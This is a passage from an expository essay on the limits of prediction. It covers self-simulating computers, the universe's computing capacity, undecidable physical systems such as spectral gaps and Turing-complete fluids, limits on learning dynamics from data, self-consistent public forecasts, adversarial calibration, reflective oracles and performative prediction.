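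The angle brackets stand for a single string that spells out both. That string is longer than n, so no finite memory can satisfy the equation. Popper's diary fails for the same reason. A computer therefore cannot hold a spelled-out record of the whole universe's present state. It can hold its own program and, once its memory has grown, a full record of its state at some earlier time. Breuer's theorem also concerns the present, so it does not conflict with Wolpert's result.

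The restriction to "spelled-out" descriptions matters because Kleene's theorem also gives a finite program q that prints w followed by q's own text. If the computer's memory contains only q and the computer sits idle, q is a complete, compressed description of the present state of the universe. The computer could even write q in advance if it worked out the environment's future state early enough and then did nothing more. But running q to read the description changes the computer's memory, so the printout describes a past state.

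A running computer has a harder time predicting its own behavior in advance. If it simulates its own operation step by step, it must do everything it was going to do anyway, plus the work of simulating. It can still take shortcuts where its behavior is simple. A program counting to a trillion can predict that it will still be counting a second from now without going through the steps in between.

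Self-simulation is also less impressive than it sounds, because a computer can take shortcuts. Wolpert describes a computer that only counts until time t, so its own state at that time is easy to write down. It can then calculate the environment's state. He calls this a mild form of cheating, and shows that a computer can repeat the procedure in stages so that it is calculating throughout. The theorem guarantees a correct output, but producing that output may not take any deep self-knowledge.

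The theorem also takes the environment's starting state as given. In Wolpert's example of a laptop that simulates the universe, someone loads the state of everything outside the laptop, including their own. Kleene's theorem does not help anyone collect that information, and Ismael's doubts about whether an embedded observer could know the total state still apply.

In the journal version of *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) concludes that we might be in a simulation run by ourselves. He thinks it would then be meaningless to ask which of the identical versions is really us. His proof shows only that this is mathematically possible, not that it is likely. The people running the simulation also couldn't use it to foresee their own future, because it would finish calculating each moment only after they had lived through it.

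### Knowing today what we shall discover tomorrow

Popper's other argument concerns knowledge rather than memory. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of human knowledge influences history and no rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow. His reason for the second premise was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

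*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes this passage, describes a hypothetical person in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. That person would already have made much of the discovery. Mises Wire, an online magazine, calls the second premise the crucial one and questions whether it holds.

The premise that a predictor can't foresee its own discoveries is true of their content. Suppose a computer will first find a certain proof on Tuesday. If on Monday it finished a correct simulation of its complete Tuesday state, the simulation would contain the proof, so the computer would have found it on Monday. This fits Wolpert's result, since a computer that simulates itself in full reaches Tuesday's discovery only after Tuesday.

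But someone can predict that a discovery will be made without predicting its content. A person whose computer is checking a million cases at a steady speed can know on Monday that the answer will arrive by Tuesday, without knowing what it will be. A teacher can also foresee what her pupils will discover in next week's geometry lesson, because she already knows it. The argument applies to a "we" that includes everyone whose knowledge might help, including the predictor. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) states his claim more carefully in its abstract, as the view that nobody can completely predict the growth of knowledge from within the world. That is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that nobody can predict the course of history. Many historical events depend little on new discoveries, and others depend only on whether somebody makes one.

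### How much could the universe compute?

Kleene and Wolpert put no limit on memory or running time. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated the limits for a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe. Since the Big Bang, it could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, such as flipping a bit, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can store information, the number of bits also rises to about 10¹²⁰.

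The first figure comes from a theorem of quantum mechanics by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the constant in Heisenberg's principle. Lloyd estimated the universe's energy by multiplying its density ρ by c², where c is the speed of light, and by a volume of (ct)³, where t is the universe's age. Multiplying the resulting rate by t gives

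operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

This comes to roughly 10¹²⁰ for a density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic meter and an age of about ten billion years. Lloyd ignored factors such as 2π, which hardly matter for numbers this large.

The number of bits depends on how many distinct states the matter could be in. The number of bits would be greatest if all the matter turned into radiation. Lloyd found that it would then be about the number of operations raised to the power ¾, or 10⁹⁰. The larger figure, which includes gravity, is the area of the universe's horizon divided by the square of the Planck length, a tiny distance at which quantum effects and gravity both matter. Lloyd urged caution about this figure because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

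No finite number of bits could describe Laplace's Newtonian world, because positions in it are infinitely precise. Quantum mechanics makes the amount of data finite, but no predictor inside the universe could store it all. Lloyd points out that his figures are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. A computer with a millionth of the universe's energy would run out of memory, and it could perform at most a millionth of the operations in the same time, so a direct simulation would take at least a million times as long as the events themselves.

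This quantifies Maynard Smith's objection, but only for a simulation that follows every particle. Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the world's computers around 2001 could store about 10²¹ bits and had performed about 10³¹ operations in two years. Astronomers need only a tiny fraction of that storage and computation to forecast eclipses.

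## Are there physical questions that no algorithm can answer, even from outside?

Wolpert's theorems and the box with two lights don't limit a demon outside the universe, but another family of results limits even that demon if it works by following an algorithm. Physicists and mathematicians have designed systems, so far only on paper, with simple and completely known laws. No algorithm can answer every question about what these systems will eventually do.

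These proofs all use the same method. Each describes a physical system that can carry out the steps of any computer program, and in which some event happens exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether the event happens would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### A particle that computes

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) showed how to do this with a single moving particle. He began with a Turing machine, an idealized computer in which a head with a finite number of internal states moves along an endless tape of symbols. At each step the head reads one symbol and, depending on that symbol and its state, may write a new symbol, change state, and move one place left or right. Every program can run on some Turing machine.

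To turn the machine into motion, one first writes the tape as two numbers. Suppose the head is reading the first of the symbols 1, 0, 1, with two more 1s to its left and 0s everywhere else. The symbols from the head rightward become the decimals of y = 0.101. Those on the left, read outward from the head, become the decimals of x = 0.11. The whole tape is now a point (x, y) in a square. Moore's own coding differs in detail, but it works in the same way:

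1. The first decimal of y is the symbol under the head, so the part of the square that contains the point shows what the head is reading.
2. To change that symbol from 1 to 0, one subtracts 0.1 from y, which moves the point a fixed distance.
3. If the head moves right instead, leaving the 1 unchanged, the 1 passes from y to x, giving y = 0.01 and x = 0.111. This multiplies y by ten and drops the whole number, and divides x by ten and adds 0.1. A block of the square is stretched in one direction and squeezed in the other.
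4. The head's internal state becomes a few extra symbols next to the head, so it also corresponds to a part of the square.

The particle passes upward through a flat surface at the point (x, y). Mirrors then send it back around to cross from below at the next point. Pairs of curved mirrors stretch and squeeze the blocks of the square. Each block needs its own set of mirrors, but the number of blocks is finite, so a finite number of mirrors is enough.

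The machine's halting state corresponds to a region A of the surface, and the particle passes through A if and only if the program stops. Therefore, no algorithm can correctly tell for every starting point whether the particle will ever pass through A, even when given the exact starting point.

Moore contrasted this with ordinary chaos. A standard chaotic map shifts the digits of a point by one place at each step. A demon that knows every digit can skip ahead, because the fifth digit a thousand steps from now is the 1,005th digit today. Moore's own system has no general way to skip ahead. He thought it plausible that three bodies attracting one another, the problem Laplace could not solve exactly, might be as complex as his system. *Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) lists as an open problem whether any number of such bodies can simulate every Turing machine.

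### A material whose properties depend on a program

Many physicists want to know whether a material has a spectral gap, which is a gap between the lowest energy the material can have and the next lowest. A material with a gap needs a definite minimum of energy to leave its lowest state, while a gapless one can leave it with an arbitrarily small amount. Much of a material's behavior at low temperatures depends on whether it has a gap.

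In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a material has a spectral gap from a description of its particles' interactions. For every whole number n, they wrote down rules for particles on a square grid, with the digits of n encoded in the strengths of the interactions. Each particle interacts only with its neighbors, and the rules are the same everywhere. The material has a gap of at least 1, in units where no interaction is stronger than 1, if a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, stops on input n, and it is gapless if the machine runs forever.

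The construction has four main steps.

1. The interactions make the lowest-energy state a record of a computation, with all of its steps present at once in a quantum superposition. The computation first recovers n from the interaction strengths and then runs the universal machine on it.
2. A small energy penalty applies to the halting state, so a computation that stops raises the lowest energy.
3. The penalty from one computation fades as the computation gets more room. To make up for this, the particles also form a pattern of tiles containing squares of ever larger sizes, and each square runs its own copy of the computation. If the program stops, the number of squares large enough to show it grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total penalty.
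4. The last step combines these particles with a material already known to be gapless. Its closely spaced energy levels sit just above the lowest state if there is no penalty, and the penalty lifts them out of the way if there is one.

The proof is about a grid that grows without limit. A grid of any fixed size has finitely many energy levels, which a computer can calculate to any accuracy, although the work grows exponentially with the number of particles. Physicists usually study large materials by simulating small ones and extrapolating, and the theorem shows this can fail. One of these materials can look gapless at every size up to some threshold, where a gap of 1 appears. No algorithm can calculate the threshold for every such material.

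Cubitt and colleagues called their models "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and they did not know whether the result would still hold after small changes in the interactions. Several of them later extended the result to a single chain of particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) partly answered the question for the chain, proving in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that an arbitrarily small change can make the problem decidable.

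Special markers, rather than tiles, multiply the computations in the chain by dividing it into segments. Each segment gives the chain a tiny energy bonus of at most 1/2^(2^w), where w is the number of particles in the segment. For five particles, this is already less than one four-billionth. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia added a small energy penalty ε for every marker. However small ε is, it outweighs the bonus for all segments beyond a certain length, so the chain no longer fills with long computations. One can then decide whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length, which depends on ε but not on the program.

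This result covers one family of chains and one kind of change, and the original work on the chain argued that some other small changes do no harm. The result still makes such a chain less likely to be found in a laboratory, where nobody can set an interaction strength exactly.

### Fluids that compute

In theory, fluids can compute too. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020), Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas smoothed Moore's map of the square into a map of a disk, then designed a steady flow that crosses the disk repeatedly. The map gives the point where a speck will next cross the disk, so each circuit performs one step of a computation. Miranda explains the result with a rubber duck, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025). Nobody has an algorithm that can always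 tell whether the duck will ever drift into a given region, even though the water's velocity at every point is known and never changes.

This fluid has no viscosity, and it flows through a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry the mathematicians altered inside a doughnut-shaped region to suit the flow. A later construction works in ordinary flat space, but Cardona and colleagues point out that its flow has infinite energy. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to fluids with viscosity. In these flows the viscosity term of the equations is exactly zero, so internal friction does not affect the computation. They also need a specially altered curved space, and the paper leaves open whether viscous flows that change over time can compute in this way.

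The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe viscous fluids, have recently raised a separate question about determinism. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that it can. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that a smooth outside force drives the fluid in this proof. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with extensive help from AI, proved that a singularity can form without any outside force. Both proofs have versions in the proof-checking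 language Lean.

So from some smooth starting states, the equations give a smooth flow only up to a certain moment. This differs from Poisson's equation of 1806, which allowed more than one future. It is a gap in the determinism of the equations, but it doesn't show that real fluids are indeterministic. The equations treat water as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so the equations stop being accurate before any speed becomes infinite.

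Breakdown is also different from undecidability, although the two subjects share a history. Dyhr and colleagues recount that in 2016 Terence Tao proposed looking for a breakdown by making a fluid carry out a computation. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a different strategy, which Tao describes as computing an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at successive scales, and then proving that an exact solution lies close to it.

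### What a deadline changes

Laplace wanted his intelligence to know the future state of the world, and nothing in these examples prevents an algorithm from computing the state at a chosen time. One can follow Moore's particle until that time, just as one can run a program for a fixed number of steps. In these examples, only questions about whether something ever happens, or about an infinitely large material, are undecidable.

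Computing with the particle or the duck also requires infinite precision. With the decimal coding above, a computation that uses a hundred places of tape on one side of the head depends on the hundredth decimal of the particle's position. In a box one meter wide, the tenth decimal already corresponds to about the width of an atom. Small disturbances also ruin the computation. Cardona and colleagues cite a theorem that no system confined to a bounded space can simulate every Turing machine in a way that survives perturbations.

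If a deterministic system has only N possible states, an algorithm can answer even the question of whether it will ever reach a given state. After N steps the system must have repeated a state, and from then on it loops, so it will never reach a state it has not already reached. But a memory of just 400 bits has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ states, more than Lloyd's limit on the operations the observable universe could have performed. For some finite systems, following the system for N steps is therefore guaranteed to give an answer but would never finish in practice.

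Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility is about this practical problem. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by going through its steps. A planet circling a single star is reducible, because we can use a formula to calculate its position a million years from now without tracing the orbits in between. Moore uses the term for his own system, where in general the best one can do is simulate it and see what happens.

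One part of this idea is a theorem. Suppose a program could work out what any program will print at step t, using only a tenth of t steps. Then somebody could write a second program that runs this shortcut on its own text and, at step t, prints something other than the predicted output. For large t it has enough time to do this, so the shortcut's answer would be wrong. No such shortcut can therefore work for every program, even when the question is only about a given step. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a precise version of this in 1965.

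The theorem doesn't show that any particular natural process is irreducible. Wolfram hypothesizes more broadly that most processes that look complex are irreducible. Even when a process is irreducible, a forecaster may not need its exact outcome. For example, an engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

Researchers disagree about how much undecidability matters in practice. In Quanta Magazine, Wolpert calls the results profound but says that they "ultimately have no implications for humans", since experiments never involve anything infinite. Moore replies that scientists depend on infinite models, and the magazine gives the example of simulations that treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. Moore is right that scientists need these models, but they are useful because their predictions hold approximately for finite things. An undecidable question has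 no approximate version if the answer depends on the thousandth decimal place. The hidden threshold in the spectral gap proof matters more, because someone extrapolating from small samples of a material could be wrong about a large but finite sample.

### Does undecidability rule out a theory of everything?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two co-authors argue that no purely algorithmic theory can describe all of reality. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a set of axioms from which an algorithm derives facts about space and time. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and his co-authors conclude that a complete theory would require a "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe cannot be a computer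 simulation, since a simulation is an algorithm.

The spectral gap result supports Faizal and Krauss's starting point. Cubitt and colleagues also proved that, whatever axioms mathematicians adopt, there are particular materials for which no one can prove from those axioms whether there is a gap. But Faizal and Krauss's conclusion about theories doesn't follow. All the rules for one of these materials fit into a few finite tables of numbers. A physicist who has the tables knows every law that governs the material, but still has no general way to derive everything those laws imply. A theory of everything, as physicists normally use the phrase, would supply the laws of our world, but it wouldn't have to include a procedure for answering every question about them.

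The argument against simulation fails for a similar reason. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any laptop can run the game. A computer that simulates a world only has to produce the next state from the present one, not answer questions about the infinite future. The physics of our universe may turn out to be uncomputable even step by step, in which case an ordinary computer could not simulate it exactly, but Gödel's theorem gives no evidence of that.

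The appeal to non-algorithmic understanding needs a further argument that human beings or nature can reach truths no algorithm can. Roger Penrose has defended a view of this kind for decades, but many logicians reject it. A person must usually know that the axioms are consistent to see that an unprovable statement is true, and Gödel's theorem does not show that they are.

### When the laws have to be learned from data

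Laplace's demon knows the laws of nature, but scientists often have only measurements, and they use programs to learn a system's behavior from that data. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) proved that some of these learning problems are unsolvable by any algorithm, even with unlimited data (*Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, published in Nature Communications in 2026).

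They consider a system that moves from state x to state F(x) at each step, where F is unknown. The data are pairs showing a state and the one that follows it. From these, the algorithm has to learn the system's basic patterns of growth, decay and oscillation. To define the patterns, let g be anything one can measure, such as the ice cover at some place in the Arctic. The Koopman operator K turns g into the same measurement one step later:

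(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

For some measurements, moving the system forward one step has almost the same effect as multiplying by a fixed number λ, so after n steps the measurement is about λⁿ times what it was. If λ is 0.9, the measurement shrinks by a tenth at each step. A complex λ describes an oscillation. For example, if each step is a month, a λ that rotates by 30 degrees per step describes a yearly cycle. The algorithm must find all such numbers, which mathematicians call the approximate point spectrum.

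Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for each of two ordinary classes of systems, no sequence of algorithms using more and more data gives estimates that approach the right answer for every system in the class. The first class contains the continuous, reversible motions of a disk that preserve area. The second contains the smooth, reversible maps of a line segment to itself, with a common limit on their steepness.

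This can happen if an adversary designs the system in stages. She starts with a system whose spectrum she knows. If the learning method works, its estimate comes close to that spectrum after using a finite amount of data. She then alters a part of the system that the data have not yet reached, so that all the data so far remain correct but the spectrum is clearly different. The method's estimate must eventually approach the new spectrum, and she then makes another, finer alteration. If the alterations are small enough, they build up to a single system in the class, and the method's estimates for that system never converge. Unlimited data doesn't help, because at every stage the method has used only a finite part of it.

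This argument does not depend on the method's computing power, and Colbrook and colleagues state that their results hold for any type of computer. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would fail, because it lacks information about F. Laplace's demon would not be affected, because it knows F.

Randomness can help, but no randomized method can converge to the right answer with probability above 50% for every system in the class. Suppose one did. At each stage, one could list its possible estimates with their probabilities and choose a small region that contains more than half of the total probability. Eventually, the estimates close to the truth would also make up more than half of the total probability, so the two regions would have to overlap. The chosen region would therefore close in on the truth, which would give a method without randomness that works for every system, and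 the first result rules that out.

According to a University of Cambridge article, the best an algorithm can do on such problems is 50/50. This figure is the chance that a method's estimates converge at all in the worst case, not the chance that a forecast is correct. The same method may converge every time for most of the systems anyone studies. The article also suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots make up facts. That is an analogy, since the theorems are about the spectra of deterministic systems, not language models.

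The problem is solvable if the system preserves area (or volume in higher dimensions), as idealized frictionless systems do, and the algorithm is given in advance a limit on how far apart F can send two nearby states. Each of the impossible classes satisfies one of these conditions but not the other. When both hold, Colbrook and colleagues have an algorithm that converges for every system and gives a bound on its error. The limit restricts how far F can send an unseen state from where it sends nearby ones, so the adversary cannot make hidden alterations.

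With only one of the assumptions, learning is still possible in a weaker sense. The algorithm must let one quantity, such as the number of data points, grow without end before it increases another, such as the number of different measurements it considers. No rule for increasing both together works for every system. Real projects can never complete this endless first stage, so their results come without a guarantee.

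They can still be good. Colbrook and colleagues applied a version of their method to monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021 and found a pattern, concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas, that shrinks by about 0.4% a month. In tests on the years 2012 to 2020, their program forecast which areas would be open water more accurately than a leading deep-learning model and a leading physical model at every lead time from two to six months. It trained in less than a second on a laptop.

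## When can a public prediction still come true?

Publishing a forecast doesn't change how fast sea ice melts, but it can change how people act. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this made economic forecasting impossible. He thought that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that made it wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*.

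In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a paper about predicting prices, and Herbert Simon published one about predicting elections. Both papers proved that a self-consistent prediction, meaning a public prediction that comes true once people have reacted to it, exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the number announced.

### An election forecast that allows for its own effect

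Simon was interested in bandwagon effects, where voters join the side that is ahead, and underdog effects, where they rally to the side that is behind. Suppose that when a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, she actually gets

R(p) = 0.62 − 0.2p

This is an underdog effect, since each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers her share by a fifth of a point. Suppose also that she would get 54% if nobody published a forecast. The pollster can then correctly predict 54% in private, but if he publishes that figure, she gets only 51.2%. Grunberg and Modigliani drew this distinction between private and public predictions. A public forecast p is correct only if p = R(p). Here 1.2p = 0.62, so p is about 0.517, and the pollster will be right if he announces 51.7%.

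For the general proof for a single number, let R be any continuous function that turns a forecast p between 0 and 1 into a result between 0 and 1. The difference R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because a vote share can't be below 0% or above 100%. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there the forecast matches the result. Such a p is called a fixed point of R. For forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the shares of five parties, the 1954 papers use a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer that extends the argument to any number of dimensions.

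Simon's result doesn't conflict with MacKay's argument about human choice, because Simon's forecast has to be true only if people hear it.

### Objections to the theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in making a correct private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a forecaster also has to know R, including how much people will believe the announcement. Suppose half the voters in the election example ignore all forecasts. The result is then the average of 0.54 and 0.62 − 0.2p, and the self-consistent forecast rises to 52.7%. A pollster who misjudged his own credibility would publish the wrong number. The objection is fair, because the theorem proves that a correct announcement exists without showing how to find it.

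Others have criticized the assumption of continuity. The cosmologist John D. Barrow wrote to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". A voter picks one candidate or another, with nothing in between. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports a related view, which it traces to Henshel, that real reactions to forecasts are rarely continuous, so the theorem hardly ever applies.

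Barrow is right about the theorem as stated, but an approximate version often holds in a large electorate. Suppose each of ten million voters switches sides when the forecast reaches a certain level, and that level is different for every voter. As the forecast rises, the result changes in steps of one ten-millionth, so some forecast comes within one ten-millionth of the result.

When many people share a threshold, there may be no correct forecast to announce. Suppose some of the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever a forecast puts her above 50%. She then gets 48% after any such forecast and 52% after any other. The best announcement, 50%, misses by two points. In general, if the result varies continuously with the forecast except for jumps, some announcement misses by no more than about half the largest jump. The size of the jump therefore matters more than whether choices are discrete.

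In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets in which people trade under uncertainty. He asked when a public prediction based on given data would be statistically correct if everyone believed it. He found that unless the data belonged to a very narrow class, such a prediction might not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

The theorem also allows more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If depositors fully believe a forecast that nobody will withdraw their money, nobody does, and if they fully believe a forecast that everyone will, everyone does. Either forecast would come true, so the forecaster's choice between them decides whether the bank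 survives.

### Why the box with two lights escapes

The box that flashes the opposite of the announced color allows only two announcements, red (0) and green (1). Its responses are R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0, so R(p) − p jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero.

Suppose the forecaster may instead announce a probability p of green. Whether this helps depends on how the box responds. If the box contains a source of randomness and flashes green with probability 1 − p, the chance of green varies continuously with p, and an announcement of 50% is correct. But if the box flashes green whenever p is at most 50% and red whenever p is higher, the chance of green jumps from 100% to 0%, so every announcement is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

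The forecaster could also toss a coin each time to decide whether to announce 50% or 51%. The box flashes green after every "50%" and red after every "51%", so over many rounds it flashes green about half the time. The announcements are therefore accurate on average if both are counted as "about 50%", but not if each is scored separately.

Randomizing would achieve more if the box had to select its color before the coin landed, as with any hidden forecast. Statisticians have worked out what a forecaster can achieve in both situations.

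### Calibration against an adversary

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announces a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities all follow consistently from one set of starting beliefs must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. If she then turns out to be poorly calibrated, she can't adjust her forecasts to correct this without becoming inconsistent. Dawid doubted that any set of starting beliefs could keep her calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out.

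Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. His proof takes up less than a page. Let nature answer a forecast of x with a probability of rain f(x), where

f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is greater

The chance of rain after a forecast of x is f(x), which is 70% for a forecast of 20% and 20% for a forecast of 80%. Since f(x) never equals x, the frequency of rain differs from any forecast that the forecaster keeps using. Like the box's rule, f avoids a fixed point by jumping at ½. A simpler adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) notes that Dawid found a different proof.

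Nature can do this before the forecast is announced. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule without randomness, anyone who knows the rule and the past weather can work out her forecast, much as Scriven's avoider works out a secret prediction.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes her forecasts can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever an adversary does. In their game, the adversary knows her method and everything that has happened so far, but he must choose the day's weather without knowing which forecast she has drawn. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), journals repeatedly rejected their paper on the ground that the result "cannot be true". They had written it by 1991, and it appeared in 1998.

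Hart's own proof is short. He calls the adversary the rainmaker and measures the forecaster's error as

calibration error = the sum over all forecasts d of (n_d/T) × |r_d − d|

Here T is the total number of days, n_d is the number of days on which she announced d, and r_d is the fraction of those days on which it rained. To show that she can keep the expected error to 10%, he argues as follows:

1. Suppose she knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any probabilities he uses. Each day she works out the chance of rain and announces it to the nearest 10%. On days when she says 70%, the true chance is between 65% and 75%.
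2. Over enough such days, chance will move the frequency of rain by no more than about 5 points, so it will be between 60% and 80%.
3. Every strategy of the rainmaker therefore has a reply that keeps the error to 10%.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games in which both players have finitely many options and may randomize. If every strategy of one player has a reply that secures a certain score, then a single randomized strategy secures that score against all of them.

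The last step is surprising because it isn't valid in general. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of all children. The step works here only because the game is finite and the forecaster can randomize.

Hart's proof doesn't give the strategy, but other proofs do. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, base theirs on choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve. Suppose it has rained too often on the "40%" days and too seldom on the "50%" days. The forecaster picks one of these two figures at random. If it rains, a 40% forecast makes the record worse and a 50% forecast makes it better, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

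The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With Hart's method, N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N, which means 1,000 days for 10% and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for 1%. Halving the error multiplies the number of days needed by eight. Researchers found a slightly faster method in 2025, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) quotes a lower bound which implies that no method can reduce this factor below about 4.6 in the long run.

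If the adversary can see the forecast before he acts, as the box does, randomizing no longer guarantees calibration for each forecast value. Foster and Hart show that the forecaster can still meet a weaker standard, continuous calibration, without randomizing. This standard combines the records of nearby forecasts instead of judging each value separately.

Even perfect calibration requires little foresight. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, but only the second forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Against a determined adversary, a calibrated forecaster may say "about 50%" forever. Foster and Vohra's theorem guarantees calibration over many days, but not the accuracy of any particular day's forecast.

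### Machines that consult their own predictor

A predictor of computer programs can also use randomness to handle contrarian programs like the one in Turing's proof. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, describes an imaginary predictor, called a reflective oracle, that can answer questions about machines that consult it.

The machines can toss coins and query the oracle while they run. Each query is roughly of the form "Is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

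Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine's own probability of returning 1 is greater than ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that such a machine can refer to itself by Kleene's theorem. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always returns 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always returns 1, and the answer is wrong again. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability ½. The machine then returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

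Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that a single oracle can meet all these conditions for every machine at once. Their proof, like those in the 1954 papers, uses a fixed-point theorem. The oracle's odds correspond to the forecast, and the theorem applies because odds, unlike yes-or-no answers, can vary continuously.

Machines that may never finish need an extra rule. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Under the definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5, as if each endless run had returned 0 or 1. Its answers therefore don't reveal whether a machine stops. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that no machine can use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem.

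No computer can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate at least one in a weak sense. For each question, the program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's odds, although nobody can tell in general when they have settled.

Reflective oracles are mainly useful in game theory, where each player's best move depends on the others' moves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all the players access to the same oracle, so they can reason consistently about one another's strategies without the endless mutual simulation that trapped Scriven's predictor and avoider. In matching pennies, for example, each player can correctly believe that the other will show heads with probability ½.

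The earlier impossibility results still hold. The oracle succeeds because it answers questions about probabilities, such as the contrary machine's odds. But someone who has to name the machine's next output will still be right only half the time on average, the same chance level that appears in Wolpert's accuracy bounds.

### Learning from results that the forecast has changed

A pollster who doesn't know R can't use the 1954 theorem to find the self-consistent forecast. Since 2020, computer scientists have studied this problem under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. They usually consider models that make a separate prediction for each person or item. For example, a video platform that predicts you will like a video shows it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers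 take that road and it fills up.

Companies usually deal with such effects by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, use it, collect the resulting data, and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its use gives the same model. In the election example, the only stable forecast is 51.7%.

Suppose the pollster publishes a forecast before each of a series of similar elections, and after the first he uses the previous result as his forecast. If he starts with 62%, the candidate gets 49.6%. He then announces 49.6% and she gets 52.1%, and when he announces 52.1% she gets 51.6%. Each error is a fifth the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so he soon reaches 51.7% without knowing the formula.

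Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a general version, in which

outcome = s + β × forecast

The stable signal s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast, and β measures the forecast's influence. In the election, s is 0.62 and β is −0.2. Retraining settles from any starting point only if β lies between −1 and 1. With a β of −1.2, the forecasts would swing more widely each time.

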